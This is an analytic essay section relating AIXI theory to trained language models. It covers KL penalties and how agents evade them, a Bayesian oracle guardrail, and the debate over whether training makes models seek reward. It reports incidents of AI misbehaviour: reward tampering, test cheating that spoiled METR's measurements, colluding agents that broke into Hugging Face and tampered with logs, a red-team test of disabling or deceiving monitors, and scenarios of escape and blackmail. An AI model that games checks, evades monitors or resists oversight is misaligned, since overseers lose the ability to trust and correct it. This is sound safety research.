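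### Staying close to a predictor of people

Developers of language models already use a milder restriction. They train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. They usually measure this distance by the KL divergence, which here is the average amount of evidence an observer would get that the text comes from the new model rather than the base model. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7.

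*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty. If $\pi_0$ is the base model, $R$ the reward and λ the strength of the penalty, the probability of the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y \mid x)/\lambda}$$

The new model never gives a reply that the base model would never give, which makes the method attractive for safety. But an improbable reply can become common. Suppose the base model gives a particular reply once in 22,000 times, and the reward for that reply is 1 higher than for every other reply. With λ = 0.1, the reply's weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the others, so the new model gives it about half the time.

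*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is a problem when the base model only imitates people the designers trust. Suppose those people would never press a red button, but the imitator has not seen enough of their behavior to be sure and presses it 1% of the time. An agent that also presses it 1% of the time is at a distance of 0 from the imitator, but at an infinite distance from the people, because it does something they would never do.

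Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator with a universal prior. For each hypothesis about how people behave, the prior also includes one in which people behave that way until some unprecedented event, such as a clock first showing the year 2050, and maximize reward from then on. If the event and the switch take 20 extra bits to describe, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first one's weight. Observing people before the event doesn't reduce that share, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then.

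Once the event occurs, the agent can start maximizing reward while adding at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, to its divergence from the imitator. As the agent keeps maximizing reward, the imitator assigns that behavior a higher probability, so further steps add almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can get arbitrarily close to the highest possible reward this way. The total divergence depends mainly on the description lengths of the event and the reward function, and on a number that sets how close the agent comes. The pessimistic agent also considers hypotheses in which everything changes at an unprecedented event, but they make it more cautious instead of allowing it to maximize reward.

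More training data helps very little. As data accumulates, simple events that had never happened gradually occur, so the agent has to wait for a more complex one. But the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

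Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. Even if the base model imitated people perfectly, a limit of 1% would let an agent take, with probability up to 1%, an action that no person would ever take. A KL limit would rule out any such action.

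#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a real system using Mixtral-8x7B, which was close to the state of the art at the time. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the Mixtral base model played the student. A small language model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

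They gave the agent a fixed budget of KL divergence from the base model for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats. This was a stricter limit than the usual per-token penalty, which they had found hard to tune. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of those four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence and then needed little to maintain it. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't force silence every time but still used almost the whole budget trying.

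GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations, and usually preferred the teacher that had received less optimization:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

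A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the base model would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations the model learned from includes a teacher repeatedly answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the base model while moving further from the people the base model imitates. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, so a low average divergence per token gives little reassurance.

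The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent amplifying a simple behaviour to which the base model assigns low probability, but nobody was harmed and the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues also concede that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the result doesn't confirm that policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple. The experiment had six usable runs on one task and used a model from before 2025, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how often the problem occurs in current systems.

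#### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the person assigns it. Suppose one credible model predicts that the person will choose left 90% of the time and right 10%, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator chooses left 60% of the time and right 10%, and asks the person what to do the remaining 30% of the time. If any credible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never chooses it on its own.

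If the agent considers enough credible models of the person, then with high probability the true model is always among them. In that case, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. The agent may have to ask for help instead of acting, but the probability of asking falls to zero over time. In 2024 nobody knew how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to rely on a small collection of neural networks instead where a catastrophe was possible.

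The paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. The golden handcuffs agent achieves the same guarantee in another way. It never takes an action that all its mentors would refuse, if $L$ is large enough and the mentors are short programs. But a human mentor is not a short program, so the theorem's formula would require an astronomically large $L$.

### A cautious oracle as a guardrail

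The same pessimism can also be used to check another system's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose an oracle that compares different theories of the world, all compatible with the data, and adopts the highest estimate of risk among them. It leaves out theories with too little credence. If the true theory is among those it considers, the oracle can't underestimate the risk, even though it doesn't know which theory is true.

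The oracle ranks theories by credence and keeps a theory only if its credence is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. It then reports the highest risk estimate among the theories it keeps. Suppose three theories have credences of 70%, 25% and 5%, and give risk estimates of 0.1%, 2% and 60% for an action. With α = 0.1, the oracle drops the third theory, because 5% is less than a tenth of 100%, and reports a risk of 2%. With α = 0.04, it keeps all three and reports 60%. Averaging the estimates, weighted by credence, gives about 3.6%, so the oracle's rule is less cautious than an average if α is too high.

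The theorem requires α to be smaller than δ times the starting weight of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the oracle never underestimates the true risk, however long it runs and whatever actions it assesses. If the data are independent samples from a fixed source, a weaker condition is enough, and the oracle can use the single theory with the highest product of credence and estimated risk once it has seen enough data. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

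Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a game with ten levers and at most 25 pulls. Higher rewards were better, but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. Over 10,000 games for each setting, an oracle with a small α prevented nearly all explosions by forbidding nearly all pulls. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like a simple average over the theories, and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that knew the true risks allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per pull, because 25 such pulls carry a 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per pull.

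The oracle can guard against forged signals by considering two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when somebody records harm. No data can distinguish them as long as the records are accurate, and with a small enough α the oracle probably keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the oracle can block the first attempt, because its worst-case rule needs only one credible theory that predicts harm. AIXI, by contrast, has an incentive to tamper because one of its explanations predicts that tampering will increase its reward.

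Much of the practical work remains to be done. Bengio and colleagues ask how to make the oracle less overcautious, how to estimate credences efficiently, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimates. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) adds that if a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, it is unclear why anyone would still use the untrusted system.

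Bengio's later work focuses more on how to train the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, 2026) proposes a neural network that approximates Bayesian beliefs about statements in ordinary language. The training data would record most texts as claims that somebody made, so that the network learns to explain the claims instead of repeating them. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are. It specifies what the conversion of texts into claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

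Their theorem also measures harm by the ideal Bayesian beliefs, whereas the 2024 bound applied to the true risk. If those beliefs give a hazard too little probability, a network that matches them perfectly will too. That might happen because the data are poor, or because the prior gives too much weight to manipulative hypotheses like Christiano's.

Even an honest forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if an oracle announces 5%, but a 90% chance if it announces 90%, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be correct, so the rule for choosing between them would largely determine whether the bank survives. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that an oracle report a set of values in such cases instead of picking one.

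## Which AIXI-based arguments apply to trained neural networks

AIXI maximizes reward because Hutter wrote reward into its definition. Nobody writes a goal into a neural network. After training a language model to predict text, its developers have it answer prompts, score each answer with a person, another model or an automatic test, and adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In the simplest version of this method, the adjustment after the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ is

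$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, η is a small step size, $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, usually the average reward. The update makes answers with above-baseline reward more likely and those with below-baseline reward less likely.

AIXI receives its reward in each percept, predicts it, and chooses actions to get more of it. In the formula above, the reward only sets the size and direction of the training algorithm's change to the network, which may never observe the reward. A trained network might pursue reward or something that usually accompanied reward during training. Anyone who applies a theorem about reward maximizers to such a network first has to show that training makes it pursue reward.

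### Does training make a network pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner imagines a person who presses a button each time an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the AI to clear the rubbish. Later, the AI realizes that it could press the button itself. It can foresee that doing so would make it press the button more often, but its training has given it no reason to want that. If it has come to care about clearing rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because it would stop clearing rubbish if it became devoted to the button. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem keeps its utility function for the same reason.

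Turner argues that training selects for high reward no more strongly than for anything that always accompanies it. If a maze gives reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object in it, training can't distinguish an agent that seeks reward from one that seeks the goal or one that seeks red things. Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the most reward, but only if they explore enough. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would quickly kill itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved a similar result about universal agents.

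Turner therefore gives AIXI only a few lines. He writes that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. This is too strong, since a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI doing its intended task. His second claim is the one that matters for this section. He says AIXI's behavior has no practical relevance, because AIXI is not the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement learning.

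Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions for their expected reward tends to earn more than trying to complete the task, so he usually expects training to select for it over time. The advantage comes from cases where the score doesn't reflect whether the task was done. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming tasks, and the tests for 20 of them would accept a fake solution. A policy of honest effort solves 70% of the tasks and earns 700 points. A policy of doing whatever passes the tests passes 70% of the 980 sound tasks and all 20 flawed ones, earning 706 points. The gain is less than 1%, but it always favours the same policy, and a long training run can amplify it.

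This calculation favours a model that aims to pass tests, which differs from one that aims at reward. Both would earn 706 points. Training can distinguish between them only if it includes opportunities to raise the reward while failing the tests, for instance by overwriting the stored number, and the model tries one. Steve Byrnes added that the order of events matters. Early in training, reward and task completion usually go together, so an agent might come to want either or both. If it mostly wants the task done by the time it can foresee the effects of training, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

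*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* takes a position between Turner's and Christiano's. It argues that escaping the laboratory would be an effective way for an AI that wants to wirehead to raise its reward, because a copy of the AI outside could blackmail the staff into setting the reward to the maximum. But the post concedes that a given training run may never find this strategy, because reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best policy in a complex environment.

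Whether a system aims at reward may also depend on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The paper asks for proofs or experiments that show which ones. A program that predicts its future reward and searches for actions that increase it aims at reward, as AIXI does. Turner has considered a few such systems and thinks his main points still apply, but his argument is clearest for the model-free methods that the formula describes.

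Turner has since become less confident. His 2022 argument partly relied on the idea that an agent would acquire other values before it had any concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that further training can strengthen. That text also includes many stories in which clever AIs chase reward, and the models might imitate those AIs. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer by itself. He would accept that he was wrong if a system trained without special encouragement tried to influence the reward signal and, across varied tasks, chose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward more than 70% of the time.

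Cohen and Wyeth expect broad training to favour reward-seeking anyway. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he doubts an agent could become superhuman at maximizing reward without trying to. Wyeth argued in 2026 that developers reward models on an extremely wide range of tasks, and that this training consistently encourages almost nothing except getting reward. Today's models do not receive rewards while they work, but he expects this to change as developers have them learn continually during long tasks. A capable system could then infer how well it was doing from changes to its weights, and developers might even include the reward in its input.

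Turner conceded part of this in 2022, when he wrote that training an agent to solve mazes and write sonnets might strengthen its thoughts about reward, since both tasks would reinforce them. Training on varied tasks makes a model less likely to end up caring only about mazes. But both tasks also involve doing something that somebody asked for, so a model could learn to do what people ask, or to satisfy whoever is judging, without caring about the reward value that the training algorithm uses.

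### Is AIXI blind to inner misalignment?

Another researcher told Wyeth that AIXI can't help with inner misalignment, because anyone who writes down an AIXI agent has already given it the utility function they want. Wyeth replied that a manipulative hypothesis could leave AIXI with a lasting false belief about the source of its reward. An AIXI agent that believed reward came from painting walls would behave much like a network that had learned to value painted walls.

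But a network might model exactly where reward comes from and still pursue something else, which AIXI can't do. Wyeth describes several ways this could happen to a network on its way to superintelligence. After deployment, rewards may no longer change its weights, so the aim it had in training may stop making sense. It may reflect on itself and stop pursuing reward, perhaps because it comes to treat reward as just another part of physics. Or it may always have pursued a close substitute that differs from reward only when something new happens, such as a change of president.

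Wyeth takes the last two possibilities less seriously than he once did. Neural networks worry people because they generalize well, and he thinks a network that generalizes well should behave increasingly like AIXI. He asks why a new date would break the network's goal without also breaking its abilities.

One answer is that training corrects these two kinds of error differently. A network with a wrong theory of how bridges carry weight will design bridges that collapse, and training can penalize it for that. If a network pursues a substitute for reward, training has nothing to penalize while the substitute and the reward agree. Both goals would explain every past reward equally well, as did the number on Cohen's display and the number in the camera's image. When the goals later differ, the network can use everything it knows about bridges to pursue the substitute. Wyeth says he doesn't know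 whether a superintelligence must be inner aligned in the way AIXI is, and is unsure that there is a problem at all.

### How to tell the aims apart

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues defined reward hacking broadly enough to cover both tampering with the reward and finding loopholes in the task. Turner thinks this explains why many people took later reports of cheating as evidence against his essay. The difference between the two is easiest to see in situations that an experimenter could set up:

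| Situation | The model aims to do the task | It aims to pass the check | It aims at reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake solution would pass the check and earn reward | Does the task | Submits the fake | Submits the fake |
| The model can set its stored reward to the maximum, but its work would still fail the check | Does the task | Tries to pass the check | Changes the stored reward |
| Somebody will check the work, but no reward will follow | Does the task | Tries to pass the check | Has no reason to do the task |

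A fake solution alone can't show whether a model aims to pass the check or to get reward. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may value reward for its own sake, pursue it as a means to another goal, use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeat a phrase from its training text.

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, it can be hard to say whether a model attacked its reward directly or exploited an ordinary loophole. In one reported case, a model that had to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that it always returned zero. One commenter called this a direct attack on the reward. Byrnes counted the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make the behaviour an ordinary loophole.

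The distinction affects safety priorities. If a developer were sure that a model sought only reward, they could worry much less about inner misalignment but would need to focus much more on protecting the computer that calculates the reward. Some researchers doubt that the distinction matters, because a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite and a model that games its tasks is already bad enough.

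### What trained systems have done

People who had worked on AIXI brought its problems into deep learning. Shane Legg studied AIXI before he co-founded DeepMind, and he, Leike, Orseau and Everitt helped write *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The paper presents eight small worlds, including ones about shutdown, self-modification and safe exploration. In each, the agent sees a reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers wanted. In one world, the agent earns reward for watering tomatoes, but it can also step on a tile that acts as a simple delusion box by making every tomato look watered. Two deep learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, failed to solve the eight worlds satisfactorily.

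The tomato world shows that an agent can interfere with its observations without planning to get reward. A2C and Rainbow do not plan with a model of the world, but they can wander onto the tile, collect a high reward, and become more likely to return. AIXI would predict that reward in advance, whereas these agents needed only trial and error because the world was small enough to make the tile easy to find.

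*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic paper, tested whether the language model Claude could be led, step by step, from milder forms of cheating to one that is much harder for a model to discover, changing its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, even though the function was plainly broken. He takes the result as support for his view. Claude did tamper with its reward, but far too rarely to show a stable aim.

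A low rate is only partly reassuring, however. At a rate of 8 in 33,000, a model would tamper about 240 times in a million trials. If the tampered function returned a high reward, the training algorithm would reinforce the tampering each time. The count measures how often a model tried tampering, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do after tampering had been rewarded.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained reasoning models on narrow sets of questions, using graders designed to reward incorrect answers. The models became increasingly misaligned across many domains as training continued. The effect was stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models that also had safety training. Anthropic's research from November 2025 likewise linked reward hacking to wider misalignment.

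AIXI would learn to give wrong answers wherever they were rewarded, but would have no reason to behave badly elsewhere. The networks rewarded for wrong answers also changed in ways that had not been rewarded, so their general misalignment is neither reward-seeking nor task-gaming. *Persona Features* notes that a reward is a single number and carries little information, so general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it. Turner's account, in which reward shapes the model, fits this result better than AIXI does.

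Cheating in tests has become common enough to spoil measurements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in working time for a skilled person, before a model fails half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
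| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. According to R&D World, METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before.

Sol's cheating is task-gaming. An outside evaluation doesn't adjust a model's weights, so cheating in it earns no training reward. A model that cheats anyway may have learned a habit of passing checks by any available means. It could also be seeking reward and unable to tell a test from training, and we can't rule this out from the cheating rate.

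The closest match to the AIXI arguments came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what Greenblatt and METR found. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unapproved channel. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout the benchmark. They then spent several days researching together how to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

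Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, gave a simpler motive, that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators later concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the scorer worked.

The incident is best classed as task-gaming, because the agents had a benchmark to pass. Cohen predicted that an advanced agent would experiment on whatever produces its reward, because it wants reward and is unsure where it comes from. Passing a benchmark is different from receiving reward, even if developers often use benchmark results to calculate reward. Still, these agents did study the device that produced their score, and the incident shows that task-gaming can lead to the same investigations, and the same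 attacks on outsiders, that Cohen's argument predicted.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculatively calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that a model tries to appear to have done well, across many kinds of task and sometimes at the expense of other goals. The post considers this similar to reward-seeking. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate which motives drove the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. Without these investigations, Turner and Cohen can both explain most of the recorded incidents.

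### Language models as approximate universal predictors

AIXI's theory of prediction might apply to language models even if they don't pursue reward, because compression connects the two. A predictor can compress a text by giving shorter codes to the words it considers more likely. A word with predicted probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A 1,000-word text therefore takes 3,000 bits if the predictor gives each word a probability of 1/8, and 2,000 bits if it gives each word 1/4. Developers train language models to minimize this number of bits, up to a constant factor, so any improvement in prediction also improves compression.

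Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal compressor in this sense, because its total loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits. Experiments suggest that networks can move some way towards this ideal. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Google DeepMind, 2023) found that a language model trained mainly on text compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although those formats were designed for images and audio. This comparison favours the model because it leaves out the model's own size. *Learning Universal Predictors* took a more direct approach, training networks on the output of randomly chosen programs run on universal Turing machines. The results suggest that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data.

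*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Wyeth, combines these ideas. It suggests viewing the training of a huge model on internet text as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. Following AIXI's recipe would then mean adding search and planning to the predictor. The paper concludes that current methods could perhaps lead to superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but calls its arguments neither complete nor conclusive. It also concedes that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

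AIXI is a learning algorithm and a deployed language model is the result of one, so *From AGI to ASI* recommends comparing AIXI with a network's architecture and training method, or comparing the trained model with an AIXI that has already seen the same data. A more specialized method may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, because AIXI is guaranteed to win only as the range of tasks becomes broad enough. AIXI also updates its beliefs after every percept, forever. The paper lists continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning among the weaknesses of present models.

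A low average loss can also hide rare failures. Suppose that a network matches the ideal predictor except on one input in a million, where it gives the right answer a probability a million times too low. That mistake adds about 20 bits to the loss on that input but only 0.00002 bits to the average loss, a difference nobody would notice. Showing that a network predicts nearly as well as Solomonoff's predictor on average therefore gives little assurance about rare inputs, where a manipulative hypothesis or an ordinary gap in the training data might lead to a bad prediction.

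When a language model acts, its earlier mistakes can also lead it to make more. The model predicts the whole conversation, including its own replies, by the same rules, so in this respect it resembles joint AIXI more than AIXI. It may therefore treat mistakes in its earlier replies as evidence that it is continuing a text by a careless writer. AIXI would not make this inference, because it takes its own actions as given.

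Reinforcement learning further weakens the comparison between AIXI and trained networks. Wyeth thinks AIXI theory makes roughly the right assumption about what developers can see. AIXI's beliefs consist of programs, and by Rice's theorem no general method can tell from a program's text what the program will do. But developers can still use the probabilities that the whole mixture of programs produces. A pretrained network is similar, since its predictions are explicit but its internal workings are hard to read. Reinforcement learning then turns the predictor into a policy, and any planning happens inside the network. Wyeth concedes that AIXI theory may therefore overestimate how much developers can see. *From AGI to ASI* describes whether such models learn to plan implicitly as an open question.

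### Interference with reward

Cohen still argues that the claim about reward maximizers applies, almost unchanged, to advanced agents. Wyeth's version is weaker, since he expects statements about AIXI to hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all. Others have dropped the premise about reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that reward hacking was long a "theoretical curiosity" in classical reinforcement learning, but treats it as a systemic risk in large models. Its argument assumes only that a model may satisfy a flawed measure of success without achieving what the measure stands for.

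Some of the repairs proposed for AIXI apply to trained networks better than others. Dewey and Hibbard proposed replacing reward with a different utility function, but a trained network has no place where a designer could write one. Decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about a situation from reports made in other situations, is easier to apply because it concerns the training data. A developer can have people assess a model's work using evidence that the model could not alter. This helps whether the model has learned to pursue reward, has learned to pursue passing the check, or has only found a trick by chance.

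The older argument also affects how to interpret good behaviour. Cohen expects a far-sighted agent not to tamper until it can get away with it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which one of its researchers played the part of the AI and got past the monitors then in use without much trouble, either by switching them off or by deceiving them. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. A model that has to plan in readable text has good reason to expect discovery, so its restraint is weak evidence about what it would do if it could plan in private.

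### Shutdown

Some results about death and shutdown do not apply to language models. Martin and colleagues interpret the amount by which AIXI's probabilities fall short of 1 as its chance of dying, but a language model's next-token probabilities always add up to 1. Their result that adding a constant to every reward can change an agent's behavior also does not apply if each training run ends with exactly one reward, because the constant then raises every policy's average equally. It does apply if some runs end early and receive no reward.

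Suppose a model can do a job by a fast method, which gets a reward of 1, or a slow one, which gets 0.8. Operators interrupt the fast method 30% of the time and never interrupt the slow one. If an interrupted run gets a reward of 0, the fast method averages 0.7, so training favours the slow one, and the model has in effect learned to avoid interruptions. Developers could instead leave out the interrupted runs and compare each remaining run's reward with the average of the others. The fast method then averages 1, so training favours it.

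This follows the reasoning that Orseau and Armstrong applied to Sarsa, and developers can use it without believing that a model cares about reward or survival. It has a drawback that does not arise in Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot example. If operators stopped the fast method because it was dangerous, they would discard the evidence of the danger and have to teach the model about it in some other way.

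The argument that a capable agent will resist shutdown to protect its future rewards depends much more on the debate about aims. A model that aims only to finish its present task could resist shutdown until the task is done, but it would have no reason to guard a reward channel far into the future. Thornley's approach avoids the question by training preferences about shutdown directly. Cullen and colleagues have tried it on language models and in small grid worlds, where it is much easier to check what an agent has learned.

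### Dependence on the prior

The closest thing a trained network has to a prior is the model that reinforcement learning starts from. *Persona Features* provides some evidence that this starting model matters, because models with and without safety training responded differently when graders rewarded wrong answers. The paper hypothesizes that the starting model has more influence when a network learns from its own answers than when it learns from examples written in advance.

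The reason resembles AIXI's trouble with actions it never takes. Training can reinforce only the answers a model gives. If a model tries a certain behaviour once in a million runs and trains for 100,000 runs, there is about a 10% chance that it will ever try it. A model can therefore fail to discover a better strategy or a way to overwrite its reward. Commentators on current training systems disagree about how likely models are to discover the latter. One thinks a model would hardly ever find a way to rewrite the reward in a well-built system, while another considers the discovery quite natural.

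But networks and AIXI fail to explore for different reasons. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI evaluates pressing the second button and avoids it because it predicts punishment. A network may never produce that action at all. Showing the network examples can correct this, whereas no amount of experience with the first button will change AIXI's prediction about the second.

*From AGI to ASI* accepts that the choice of universal machine may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, and suggests training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This is sensible for prediction, but it leaves the difficulty that Leike and Hutter found for agents, because extra data helps an agent only if it covers the results of actions the agent would otherwise avoid. Text does cover many of these results, such as what happens when someone walks off a cliff.

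### Caution

Developers already use a weak form of caution when they penalize a model for moving too far from its base model. Cohen and colleagues showed how an advanced agent could get around this penalty, though they concede that current systems are too weak to show exactly the failure they predict. Their AIXI-based criticism applies to any model that combines a learned predictor with strong pressure for reward.

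The remedies proposed for AIXI are harder to carry over to trained networks. A golden handcuffs agent behaves well because it assigns some probability to a reward of $-L$, although it has never received one. A designer can write $L$ into AIXI's definition but has no way to write it into a network's weights, and a network that has only ever received rewards between 0 and 1 may have no expectation about a reward of −1,000. Developers would have to find a way to train the network to expect that such a reward is possible, then check that this expectation extended to situations the training had not covered.

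Wyeth hopes for engineering substitutes. For example, a model might detect that a situation differs from its training data, perhaps by comparing several networks and acting cautiously when they disagree. Suppose four networks each have a 10% chance of missing a hazard. If their errors are independent, all four miss it in only 1 in 10,000 cases. If they share a blind spot because they learned from the same data, they all miss it in 10% of cases and never disagree about it. The agents in Cohen's theorems avoid this problem by considering every credible hypothesis, which a handful of networks can't do.

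Wyeth also suggests training models only on short-term feedback, as a practical version of the short horizon that removes BoMAI's incentive to influence the world outside its room. This requires no access to the model's beliefs. But he says developers are moving towards models that work on longer tasks and keep learning as they work.
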